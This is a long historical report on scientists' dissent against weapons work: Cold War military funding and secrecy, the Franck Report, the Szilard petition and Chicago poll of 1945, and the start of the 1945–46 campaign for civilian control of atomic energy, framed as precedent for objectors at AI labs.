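# Scientists and Engineers Against Their Own Weapons Work: Precedents from the Manhattan Project to Star Wars, and What They Mean for AI Labs

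## Background: scientists, military work and ways of objecting

Between 1944 and the late 1980s, scientists and engineers in the United States and allied countries repeatedly tried to change, slow or stop weapons programmes they had a part in. Some had designed the weapons or advised the government on them, and others held university posts that depended on military money. Insider dissent means objection by people who work on or officially advise a programme, whether they use its internal channels or go to the public. A few of these efforts ended with a policy close to what the objectors wanted. Others failed outright, and historians still disagree about how much the scientists influenced either result. These efforts are relevant again because employees of frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to object to parts of their employers'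 work.

### Military money

Before the Second World War, federal money played a small part in American academic physics. The war brought a large radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), dozens of smaller efforts and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Federal funding kept growing after 1945. According to the historian Paul Forman's figures, as summarised in an MIT lecture (Kaiser 2020), US funding for basic physics, meaning research not aimed at a particular device, grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the war. Defense-related agencies supplied 96 percent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, even though a civilian National Science Foundation had existed since 1950. These percentages count the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as a defense agency, which raises them, but the choice is reasonable because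 the AEC, though nominally civilian, ran the nuclear weapons complex.

Physics Today's *Cold War science* reports that half of the Office of Naval Research's research money went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities. A professor could be funded by the Navy without working on weapons, which later made it hard to agree on what a refusal of military work should cover. Still, Phelps and Pollard (1956), in *Physics, physicists, and security*, judged that a high proportion of American physicists' working hours over the previous fifteen years had related to national security in some way. The nuclear weapons laboratories also grew quickly. Livermore, in California, grew from just under 700 staff in 1953 to over 3,000 in 1958, according to Bridger (2011) in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*.

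Physicists and their employers depended on each other, at least for a while. Objectors have leverage when ignoring them would hurt the decision-maker, and physicists' leverage came partly from their scarcity. Kaiser (2020) reports in *Cold War Classroom* that in 1948 the AEC built two large particle accelerators, although its scientific advisers thought one was enough, because it did not want to hurt physicists' morale. In 1963 the job registry of the American Institute of Physics had 514 openings for 449 students. By 1968 there were 253 openings for 989 students, and by 1971 only 53 for 1,053. The registry counts only people who sign up, so these ratios probably exaggerate the shortage of jobs, but a swing this large is real. Employers who feared losing physicists in 1963 had little reason to by 1971, and the largest campus protests against military research took place between those years.

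Early computing also depended on military money. The Army paid for ENIAC, the first American digital electronic computer, and its first job, in 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Over the next fifteen years, government supplied roughly three-quarters of the field's funding, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The SAGE air-defense system, which fed radar data to computers in 23 centres, cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion, and 7,000 to 8,000 IBM employees worked on it at its peak. In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency opened a computing office that soon influenced computer science more than any other government body. A commercial industry that could survive without government contracts emerged only in the 1960s, and by the National Research Council's account the Defense Department long remained the top funder of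 computing research. Computer scientists who attacked a Pentagon programme in the 1980s were therefore opposing their field's main funder.

Some physicists also used their expertise as government advisers. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee. A more secretive group named Jason recruited younger physicists to work on military problems. Advisers had access that laboratory employees lacked, but only while the president wanted their advice. By Bridger's account, Richard Nixon dismantled the advisory system after several advisers publicly opposed him.

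### Clearance and secrecy

Secrecy in atomic research began with the physicists. In 1940, while a government committee declined to impose any controls, Leo Szilard and others held back papers on nuclear fission to keep them from German researchers. One of those papers identified graphite as a good material for a reactor, and Quist suggests in *Security Classification of Information* that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had read it. Civilian science administrators then introduced secrecy pledges and compartmentalisation, the rule that each person learns only what a particular task requires, to convince the armed forces that academics could keep a secret. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, enforced the rule far more strictly. As a side effect, it made dissent harder, because most employees did not know enough to object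 to the programme as a whole, and those who did could not freely discuss it with colleagues at another site.

Congress carried this regime into peacetime. Section 10 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, except what the AEC decided could be safely published. Such information is "born classified", a phrase Quist explains. It is secret as soon as anyone produces it, even a private person with no government contract, and no official decision is needed.

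A person who passed on restricted data with reason to believe that it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison. Actual intent to do either raised the maximum to twenty years, and a jury that found intent to injure the United States could recommend life imprisonment or death. Few objectors risked these penalties, because few wanted to disclose a secret. The provision on access was the one that affected ordinary working lives. Before anyone could see restricted data, the FBI had to report on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the AEC had to determine that access would not endanger security.

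The government can revoke a security clearance without convicting anyone of a crime, and a weapons scientist who loses clearance loses the job. The term "associations" could also be read broadly at a time when support for an agreement with Moscow could itself look suspicious. In the best-known case of reprisal, meaning punishment for dissent, J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 after advising against the hydrogen bomb. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, the physicist von Hippel (2024) describes how the FBI also put scientists who argued for arms control under heavy surveillance.

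An employee could still speak about politics, morals and textbook physics, but could not cite the best evidence publicly. The AEC, which made the weapons, also decided which atomic data could be published, so it controlled much of what its critics could cite. An insider could write a well-documented memorandum that almost nobody would read, or a public article without the decisive numbers. Academic scientists on open grants were freer to speak, and their disputes were often about classified research, whose results they could share only with people the government had cleared.

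### Exit, voice and the forms of objection

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. The physicist Joseph Rotblat chose exit from the Manhattan Project, leaving the Los Alamos laboratory in 1944 once he knew that Germany had no serious bomb project. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory chose voice. They kept their jobs and, in June 1945, sent the Secretary of War a report arguing against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. Hirschman noted that voice carries more weight when the listener believes the speaker might leave, but that a person who does leave can no longer press for change from inside the organisation.

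Scientists rarely quit in protest. Victor Weisskopf, who stayed at Los Alamos after Germany's surrender, wrote decades later that the thought of quitting "did not even cross my mind". He said his early misgivings had faded as the daily work absorbed him. Bridger, who quotes him, finds that the Manhattan Project generation mostly trusted persuasion and worked through available channels.

The mildest of those channels is the internal memorandum. It breaks no rule and can use classified facts, but its reader can ignore it without anyone outside noticing. A petition shows that several people share a view, so an official can no longer treat it as one person's eccentricity, but it also gives a list of names to anyone who wants to investigate the signers. Lobbying appeals to legislators, who control budgets and statutes, and works best when they are undecided. In public technical criticism, an expert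 explains in print or in testimony why a system will not perform as its sponsors claim. This gives doubtful politicians an argument they could not have made themselves, but it works only when unclassified physics is enough to make the case.

Refusal fits neither of Hirschman's categories well, because a person who declines certain work or money, alone or by joint pledge, may keep the same post and continue to speak out. The usual objection is that someone else will do the work. The physicist Eugene Wigner, whom Bridger quotes, held that somebody will always build a great weapon once people can see that it is possible. In his view, the hydrogen bomb would have arrived by 1960 even without Edward Teller, its chief advocate. Wigner may well have been right about the bomb, but refusal can still matter if it delays a weapon long enough for a treaty or a change of government. Some refusers were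 also not trying to stop a weapon. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote after Hiroshima of "an acute attack of conscience" over war work whose use he could not control, and moved away from weapons-related fields. He was concerned about his own share in the result, which a willing replacement would not change.

A person who resigns loses all their access at once, but can draw attention by resigning publicly. Several disillusioned science advisers of the Vietnam years left quietly, giving up their access without putting any visible pressure on the government.

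Objectors built standing organisations because attention to an issue does not last. Von Hippel writes that the atomic scientists' influence faded soon after the war, as the public lost interest and the scientists went back to research and teaching. An organisation with an office and a staff can keep going until the next vote, though it can also decline, as the Federation of American Scientists did in the 1950s.

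Finally, the back channel consists of unofficial talks between citizens of rival states whose content reaches their governments. These talks address whether the other side would accept a limit too, which domestic protest cannot settle. They also expose the participants to serious suspicion. When the physicist Niels Bohr proposed such contacts in 1944, Winston Churchill considered having him confined.

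### Deterrence and missile defense

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by maintaining a believable threat of retaliation. Opponents of the policy accept that definition. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear Deterrence is the Existential Threat, not the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2024) starts from it and calls deterrence a myth. In the 1950s, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles described the American version as a "deterrent of massive retaliatory power", and the US stockpile grew from about 1,000 weapons in 1953 to about 18,000 in 1960. A missile defense system is meant to destroy attacking missiles or warheads before they reach their targets. In the 1960s, the interceptor missile was known as an antiballistic missile (ABM). If each side's safety depends on its ability to retaliate, one side's missile defense weakens the other side's deterrent.

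Suppose a country keeps 100 missiles for retaliation, and its planners believe that 50 must arrive to deter an attack. Its rival then builds a defense that stops 60 percent of incoming missiles. Only 40 of the 100 would now get through, so the country would need 125 for 50 to arrive. It would probably build more than that, because nobody can test a missile defense against a real attack, and cautious planners will assume it works as well as its builders claim. Missiles take years to produce, so they will also start building before the defense is finished. They also have to consider that the rival might strike first. If that strike destroyed 70 of the 100 missiles, a defense that would be ineffective against the full force might work against the remaining 30.

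Something like this did happen. Von Hippel notes that weapons designers, anticipating missile defenses, developed missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. The argument applies less to a defense around a country's own missile silos, which threatens the other side much less because it protects the country's ability to retaliate but leaves its cities exposed. Supporters of missile defense also reply that deterrence can fail, by accident or through a reckless leader, and that a government should then have some protection to offer.

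### Judging what the objectors achieved

Von Hippel concludes that scientists were able to change nuclear policy when the public was interested. He took part in the contacts with Soviet scientists in the 1980s, so he is well informed but not neutral. *The Ultimate Battle*, a study of the scientists around the first atomic bomb, finds them largely ineffective and attributes this to their political naivety. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods and demands. Bridger lists three aims of the early atomic scientists: a demonstration of the bomb in an uninhabited place, sharing information with the Allies, and civilian control of atomic energy. Bridger credits them with some success only on the last.

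Judging whether objectors succeeded starts with establishing what they asked for, in the words they used at the time. The next step is to check whether the outcome met that demand in full, in part or in name only. Most claims of success are hard to defend once other explanations for the outcome are considered. For example, the 1963 treaty that confined nuclear tests to underground sites followed a large scientists' petition, but it also followed the Cuban missile crisis and a worldwide outcry over fallout, so the order of events alone cannot show what the petition added. Better evidence would be a decision-maker's own record that names the objectors' argument, or a vote that shifted after their testimony. Participants' memoirs are weaker evidence because people remember their own part best.

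This report also covers what happened to the objectors, including investigations and the loss of jobs, clearances and grants. These consequences indicate what someone making a similar choice might face. They don't measure how effective an objection was, and some of the people who suffered most had the least effect.

### The cases in order

- **1944–1945:** Manhattan Project scientists argue against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, in the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition.
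- **1945–1946:** Younger atomic scientists lobby Congress for civilian control, meaning a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy instead of the armed forces.
- **1955–1972:** The Pugwash conferences bring together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and the chemist Linus Pauling gathers signatures against nuclear testing.
- **1967–1972:** Scientists, among them senior government advisers, campaign against antiballistic missiles.
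- **Late 1960s and early 1970s:** Students and faculty protest against military research at American universities during the Vietnam War.
- **From 1969:** The Union of Concerned Scientists grows out of the protests at MIT into a standing organisation.
- **1985–1986:** Academic scientists pledge to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), the missile-defense research programme that President Reagan proposed in March 1983.
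- **1980s:** Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility argues that nobody could trust the software such a defense would need.

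## The Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, 1944–1945

Organised objection to the atomic bomb began at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago. Its scientists had achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942 and designed the reactors that produced plutonium. By 1943 the main work had moved to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Hanford in Washington State and Los Alamos in New Mexico. *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, by the political scientist John Mark Hansen in The Atlantic, describes how those who stayed in Chicago had time to think about how the government would use the result. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that they also had more distance from the work than their colleagues elsewhere. Los Alamos, by contrast, was still racing to assemble a bomb in the summer of 1945.

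Free time was probably only part of the reason. James Franck, who directed the Met Lab's chemistry division, had served in the German army unit that introduced chlorine gas in the First World War, and deeply regretted it. Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously. He had pushed for the bomb because he feared a German one, and by early 1945 Germany was losing the war.

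### Bohr's proposal and Rotblat's departure

Niels Bohr had raised the central issue a year before the Chicago scientists did. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, visited Los Alamos, and immediately began to worry about the arms race that would follow when the Soviet Union also had a bomb. In the summer of 1944, admirers arranged meetings for him with Roosevelt and Churchill. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, quoted by von Hippel, Bohr proposed a universal agreement in which countries would share information and be open about their industry and military preparations in return for a guarantee of common security. He suggested that scientists who knew each other across borders could make the first unofficial contacts.

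Roosevelt showed interest in talking to Stalin about the bomb, but Churchill vetoed the idea and feared that Bohr would leak secrets. Stalin had already started a bomb programme in 1943, using intelligence about the American and British one, so telling him the project existed would have given away less than Churchill thought. Bohr's plan also depended on Stalin opening Soviet industry to foreigners in exchange, and it is much less clear that he would have done so. Bohr got nothing he had asked for, but he had talked at length with physicists in the project, and von Hippel treats the Chicago scientists as continuing his effort the following year.

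Joseph Rotblat, who later helped run the Pugwash conferences, had joined the project because Germany might build a bomb first. In November 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg indicating that German physicists were nowhere near a weapon, and US intelligence concluded that Germany had never had a serious project. Rotblat left Los Alamos in December. Von Hippel calls him the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

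Rotblat certainly left the project, but some details of his later account are open to doubt. He recalled General Groves telling a dinner group at Los Alamos that the project's new purpose was to "subdue" the Soviet Union, and Rotblat is von Hippel's only source for the story. According to IEER's *Always the Target*, the authorities did not let Rotblat discuss his decision with colleagues after he announced it, so few people could have confirmed his reasons at the time. It is uncertain whether Groves used the word "subdue" and how much the remark mattered to Rotblat compared with the news about Germany.

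Most of Rotblat's colleagues lacked the information that might have made them hesitate. IEER reports that officials had discussed Germany as a first target as early as May 1943 and had apparently rejected it. David Hawkins, Oppenheimer's special assistant and the official historian of Los Alamos, said the scientists had no idea of this. In June 1945, half a year after Rotblat left, a group of Chicago scientists wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German work until the last day of the European war. Compartmentalisation kept people working in the race with Germany, which writers on AI still cite, after the government knew that Germany had barely entered it.

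### The Franck Report

Szilard first tried to reach the president in the spring of 1945, through James F. Byrnes, who was about to become Truman's Secretary of State. Byrnes refused to pass on his memorandum, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Meanwhile, Secretary of War Henry Stimson had formed the Interim Committee, a group of top officials. OSTI's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, a history from the US Energy Department, describes the committee's task as recommending how to use atomic weapons in the war and what position the country should take afterwards. On 1 June the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on a target of military significance in Japan, as soon as possible and without warning, according to the museum's account of the Franck Report. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) quotes the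 more detailed recommendation that the target be a military installation or war plant with homes around or next to it.

Arthur Compton directed the Met Lab and sat on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel with Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 2 June he briefed his staff on the committee's findings, which set off a flurry of activity, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A committee of seven under Franck met over the following days and finished its report on 11 June. The report opposed a recommendation that the government's advisers had made ten days earlier. The biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch drafted it and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on Japan.

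Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* that the United States could not keep the bomb secret for more than a few years, because physicists everywhere, including in Britain, knew the basic facts. Russian scientists had understood the implications by 1940 and could retrace the American steps. Secrecy would also weaken in peacetime, when the project's staff scattered to universities. They also doubted that the United States could rely on a monopoly on uranium. The West controlled the largest known deposits, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land area and probably had large reserves of its own.

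The committee thought that having more bombs than anyone else would not keep the country safe, because a rival who feared falling behind would be tempted to strike first, and American industry and population were concentrated in a few cities. It estimated that within ten years a bomb with perhaps 20 kilograms of active material, of which 6 percent would react, could equal 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about three square miles of a city. Larger bombs, still under a ton in weight, could destroy more than ten square miles. A country with ten tons of atomic explosive could therefore hope to wreck at least 500 square miles, enough to cripple the United States. Without an international agreement, the only protection the committee could see was to disperse the cities and factories, which it admitted would be staggeringly difficult.

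The Franck Report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The timing was about right, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. But the test is weaker evidence for the report's reasoning, because Franck's committee had expected the Soviets to retrace the work through their own research, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given them the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

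If neither secrecy nor a larger arsenal would protect the country, its safety depended on an agreement to control the weapon. The committee believed that every major power would want such an agreement and that mistrust was the only obstacle. How the world first learned of the bomb therefore mattered, because other governments would hardly trust a country that had secretly prepared such a weapon, released it without warning on a city, and then proposed to abolish it. The committee compared the bomb with poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used, and which the public did not want it to use even to shorten the war.

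Instead, the Franck Report recommended a demonstration before representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use the bomb against Japan afterward if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a region. *False Dissenters* (2001), in American Diplomacy, rightly stresses that the report left this option open, and blames Compton for the later belief that the Chicago scientists unconditionally opposed any attack.

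A less familiar part of the Franck Report covers the case where no agreement is possible. The report argues that the arms race would then begin as soon as the bomb became known, and that the United States should delay that moment because it needed five or six years to build a substantial stockpile. Even an early demonstration would therefore be a mistake. However, the committee cautioned that without a demonstration, Congress and the public might not pay for further research, and that leaks might start the race anyway.

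So a reader who expects international control to succeed should want a demonstration, one who expects it to fail should want the bomb kept secret, and neither should want a surprise attack. The argument is clever because its conclusion against surprise use holds under either forecast. It is weaker on the benefits of such an attack. The committee wrote that the loss of trust "may" outweigh the military advantage and the American lives saved, but it did not estimate how many lives that would be, and it lacked access to the military planning it would have needed to do so. It closed with a correspondingly modest request that the government treat the use of the bomb as a question of long-term national policy and not of military expediency. Its proposals for control (rationing uranium ore, or accounting for every pound mined) were, as it said, preliminary.

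Manhattan Project officials objected even to this report and inked over passages in every copy. The committee had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a German rocket, and the censor changed the figure to a thousand. He also removed the sentence after the committee's explanation that the weapon had been built out of fear of Germany.

### The Scientific Panel's reply

Five days after the Franck Report, Oppenheimer signed a two-page memorandum for the Scientific Panel, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel noted that scientists' opinions ranged from favoring a purely technical demonstration to favoring the military use best designed to bring surrender. Its members placed themselves closer to the military end, writing that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to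 the war."

According to von Hippel, the government asked the panel whether any demonstration could be as effective as bombing cities in making Japan surrender. He objects that this question left out the lesson the Soviet Union would draw from a surprise attack. The panel itself described its task more broadly, as commenting on "the initial use of the new weapon". This description is better evidence of what its members thought they were answering. It left them free to discuss how a surprise attack would affect the chance of controlling the bomb afterwards, as Franck's committee had done, so the failure to do so was partly theirs.

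The Scientific Panel acknowledged the fear that using the bomb would damage the country's position in later negotiations, but also cited the view that military use would improve international prospects. Its members said they leaned towards the second view, and gave no reason except that its supporters were concerned with preventing war in general. They judged the demonstration by whether it would end the war, which was not the main purpose Franck's committee had given it. They did not discuss the argument for delay.

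Part of the panel's advice was close to Bohr's. It recommended that before using the bomb, the United States tell Russia, France and China as well as Britain that it had made progress on atomic weapons, and invite suggestions on how to cooperate. The panel ended by saying that it had no special competence in political, social or military problems. This was honest but odd, since its recommendation concerned exactly those problems. Officials could later cite the panel as proof that they had heard the scientists.

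Compton's position was awkward. He had allowed Franck to organise the study and forwarded the report to Stimson, but he also joined in the recommendation against it. American Diplomacy criticises him for attaching "highly-opinionated summaries" to the papers he sent on. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report itself.

### The petition

Szilard now turned to a petition and changed his argument. On 4 July he sent the text to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) explained that he based it on "purely moral considerations" because a short petition could not deal properly with arguments of expediency. He thought the chance of influencing events might be small, but wanted a large number of scientists to go on record. He wrote that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes,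 though Germans who protested would have risked life and liberty, while scientists in America risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

In the first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, dated 3 July, Szilard (1945) called atomic bombs a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities". He wrote that American air forces were already using methods over Japan that Americans had condemned when Germany used them on English cities. He asked the president to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed, but others objected to the wording, so Szilard rewrote the petition to broaden support and never submitted this version.

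The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first atomic test in New Mexico. Szilard had cut the passages on ruthlessness and the comparison with German bombing, and had changed "the destruction of Japanese cities" to "attacks by atomic bombs". The request was now conditional, asking that the United States not use the bomb unless it had published in detail the terms it would impose on Japan and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. In that event, the president should decide in light of the moral responsibilities involved. The final version accepted that a Japanese refusal might force the country to use atomic bombs, whereas the first draft had provided only for a re-examination of the American position.

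Szilard also added two paragraphs on the danger of rival powers with uncontrolled atomic weapons. He wrote that the American lead brought an obligation of restraint, and that a country that ignored this obligation would find it harder to bring these weapons under control. This is close to the Franck Report's argument, which he had deliberately left out of the first draft. The petition did not ask for a demonstration, however, so references to the Chicago scientists' "demand for a demonstration" describe only the report.

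Seventy people signed in Chicago, including Szilard, an assistant director of the laboratory and eleven junior chemists and physicists. Only two of the seven members of Franck's committee signed, Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson. Accounts of the total differ because several petitions circulated. The microbiologist Howard Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge, later went through the originals in the National Archives. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted 18 signatures on a version of 13 July, 67 on the Chicago version of 17 July and at least 67 on a text from the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, about 152 in all. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* repeats the figure of 88 signatures, which does not match his count.

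The Oak Ridge scientists wrote their own text, which did ask the United States to describe and demonstrate the weapon's powers before using it without restriction, and to give Japan time to consider the consequences of refusing to surrender. Eugene Wigner had brought Szilard's petition to the site, where it gathered signatures quickly until military authorities stopped its circulation. They said it endangered security because it implied that a usable bomb was close.

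Nobody seems to have collected signatures at Los Alamos. Edward Teller received the petition and consulted Oppenheimer, who had signed the panel's advice on the use of the bomb less than three weeks before Szilard sent the petition out. By Teller's later account, Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business meddling in this kind of political pressure, and Teller was ashamed to have given way. Gest finds no sign that Oppenheimer formally banned the petition, though some writers claim he did. Gest also cites the historian Martin Sherwin for evidence that Teller had never really disagreed with Oppenheimer, so Teller's regret may be a later addition.

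Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the president, but colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. On 19 July he gave it to Compton in a sealed envelope, to be opened only by the person authorised to open the president's mail. Compton sent the papers to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent them to Groves on 25 July. They reached Stimson's office on 1 August, after thirteen days in the War Department's chain of command and five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Stimson's assistant put them in the secret file.

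Truman had already left for the Potsdam conference in Germany when Szilard dated the petition, so even if it had been handled quickly, it would have had to reach him abroad. Stimson's absence is a weaker excuse, because Gest gives conflicting accounts of it, writing in one place that Stimson was still in Europe on 1 August and in another that he had returned on 30 July. In May 1946 R. Gordon Arneson, an Army captain who kept the Interim Committee's records, set down the official reasons for not forwarding the petition: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had had their chance to speak through the Scientific Panel, and the president was out of the country. Groves and Nichols did some harm by delaying the petition, but Stimson's office also deliberately chose not to pass it on.

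Officials misdescribed the petition in opposite directions. Arneson summarised it as a request not to use the bomb at all in the present war, which leaves out its condition. Nichols, relying on a poll, told Groves that the petitions, taken together, generally supported the existing plans.

### The Chicago poll

Compton had asked Farrington Daniels, then in charge of the Met Lab, to find out what its scientists thought. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes on five options:

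| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way that is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Give a public experimental demonstration, but make no military use of the weapon | 16 | 11% |
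| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The poll can be summarized fairly in more than one way. The first three options, which all accepted full use in the end, drew 87 percent of respondents. The second and third, which called for a demonstration and another chance to surrender first, drew 72 percent. Nichols added the first and second, and wrote in his memoirs that 61 percent favoured using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. His sum is correct but misleading, because three-quarters of that 61 percent had voted for a limited use followed by a pause. Only the 15 percent who chose the first option had endorsed anything like the plan Nichols said the scientists supported.

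The second option was the most popular and the least clear. Daniels did not define "military demonstration in Japan", which could mean bombing an isolated naval base or bombing a city. The question referred only to "any new weapons that may develop", according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*. Section chiefs showed it to some of their staff, who each put a number in an envelope. About two-thirds of the eligible academic staff voted, and Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division.

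Even the date of the poll is unclear, because Daniels wrote "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. If he had the weekday right, the vote could have been on 12 July, before the first test, or on 19 July, after it. JF Ptak Science Books puts it before the test. The poll is still the best evidence of opinion at the laboratory, because it was anonymous and included people who would not have signed a petition. A large majority favoured some step between keeping the bomb secret and full use, but they did not agree on which.

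### Were the objectors wrong, or only too late?

There is a strong case that the report and the petition could not have changed the decision to use the bomb. The Interim Committee had recommended use without warning before Franck's committee started writing, and its scientific advisers then backed that recommendation. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Gest quotes with approval, judged that by 1945 the project had too much momentum for a petition to stop it. Gest adds that he himself never seriously expected more than some influence on the choice of targets. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, liked the idea of the petition but felt that the military had made up its mind long before.

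Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy, had the access to decision-makers that Szilard lacked. He sat on the Interim Committee, dissented from its recommendation to use the bomb without warning, and put his objections in a memorandum. After resigning on 1 July, he met Truman and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had given the matter careful attention, and later said that the bomb was "just the same as getting a bigger gun than the other fellow had". Since Bard could not change the plan, Szilard's undelivered petition probably would not have changed it either, even if it had reached Truman.

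Defenders of the decision also argue that the objectors were wrong on the merits. In 1947 Stimson wrote that Japan's leaders would surrender only after a tremendous shock, and that such a shock would save many more lives than it took. Truman told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough after so terrible a war. A demonstration could also have failed in front of foreign observers, a possibility that Franck's committee did not discuss. People were dying every day the war went on. In the defenders' view, Truman also met the petition's main condition, although he never read the petition. The Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, which promised the Japanese peaceful lives, and Japan's government did not accept them.

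Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima is good evidence that revealing the bomb would speed up the arms race, but much weaker evidence that a surprise attack made the race worse than a demonstration would have. Von Hippel points out that Stalin gave his bomb programme top priority only after Hiroshima, and concludes that Bohr's concerns were correct. But Stalin had started the programme two years earlier, and a successful explosion on a desert island would also have shown him that the bomb worked. Franck's committee itself expected the race to begin by the morning after a first demonstration.

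Some of these objections are easier to answer than others. Most of the dissenters had asked the government to take a further step before using the bomb on a city, not to give up the bomb. The objection that a demonstration might fail does not apply to the petition, which asked only for published terms. The Potsdam Declaration did not mention the atomic bomb or state what would happen to the emperor, so it probably did not give Japan the terms "in detail". Stimson's article is also weak evidence. According to Gest, James Conant and McGeorge Bundy wrote much of it, and Conant and Truman had pressed for it to head off second-guessing. Clifford conceded that nobody presented Truman with a full argument for a demonstration.

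No one can settle whether a demonstration or clearer terms would have ended the war. The National Security Archive lists as open questions how much the bombs affected Japan's decision to surrender and whether the Soviet declaration of war would have been enough without them. The charge that the objectors came too late to change the decision is better supported than the charge that they were wrong, which depends on disputed facts about Japan that neither they nor the Scientific Panel had in June 1945.

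### What happened to the signers

Szilard told his colleagues on 4 July that they could protest without risk to life or liberty. The same day, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, to ask what Szilard had said to him at a meeting in 1943. Dannen (1995), in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, explains that if Szilard had mentioned secret information, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell's reply did not help Groves, because he remembered Szilard's security as "good to the point of brusqueness" and recalled mostly Szilard's anxiety about a future arms race. Szilard escaped prosecution, but in the museum's judgment he had little influence on nuclear policy afterwards.

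The junior signers had less protection. The archive file that holds the petition also contains two later lists of its signers, which sort them into "Important" and "Not Important" and in many cases give the date their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, but the lists alone do not prove it, since the project was shedding staff after the war anyway. Few signers kept working in the weapons industry, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Many could not get a clearance, and others did not want the work.

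At first Szilard did not get even the public record he had hoped for. He tried to release the petition after Hiroshima, but Groves had it classified as secret again. An officer told Szilard that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. According to Gest, the government kept the petition classified until 1958. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the Franck Report on 1 May 1946, according to MR Online. By then the scientists had formed a national federation and were lobbying Congress.

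## The campaign for civilian control of atomic energy, 1945–1946

When Japan surrendered, the Army still ran the American atomic programme, and Congress had to decide who would run it in peacetime. The scientists who had failed to influence the use of the bomb had much more effect on this decision. They could now speak in public, and most legislators knew no physics and wanted someone to explain it.

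### The May-Johnson bill

The War Department began drafting its bill before Hiroshima. Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and the lawyer William Marbury proposed a nine-member commission that included four Army and Navy officers. The notes of the Interim Committee (1945) for 19 July show that Vannevar Bush, head of the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, favoured an all-civilian commission. Royall answered that most of the work was military and that Congress would act faster if the membership reflected this. Bush also thought the censorship rules too broad, and Conant worried about the commission's sweeping power over research. Three months later, younger scientists publicly raised several of the objections that these two senior government advisers had made in private.

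Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the May-Johnson bill on 3 October 1945, and Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly. It proposed a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy to do the daily work. According to *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), the bill neither required nor barred military officers in those two posts. The commission would have custody of all ores, plants, stocks, patents and technical information. It would also have authority over research of any scale involving fission or the transmutation of elements, so a physicist with a small university accelerator would come under its rules.

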